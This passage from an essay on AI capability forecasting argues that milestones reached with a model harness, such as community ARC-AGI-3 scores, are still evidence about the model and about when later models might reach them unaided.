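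This rule makes sense for a leaderboard, but forecasters who follow it lose the early warning that harness results give. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026 were close to zero, so someone who looked only at them had little reason to expect GPT-6 Astra's result in September. The best community score came from different games, but it had already shown that models could understand the screen and plan well enough to win many of those games.

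A result reached with a harness is also evidence about the model, because a harness can't succeed with a model that is too weak, as AutoGPT's failure showed.

Fully discounting a milestone reached with a harness assumes that later models have no chance of absorbing the harness. That is reasonable for a database connection or a permission check, but for a planner or a checking loop it contradicts most recorded cases, even after a generous allowance for unrecorded ones. If the chance of absorption were only 40 percent, with a median lag of one year, there would still be a 30 percent chance that a later model would reach the milestone without the harness within two years.
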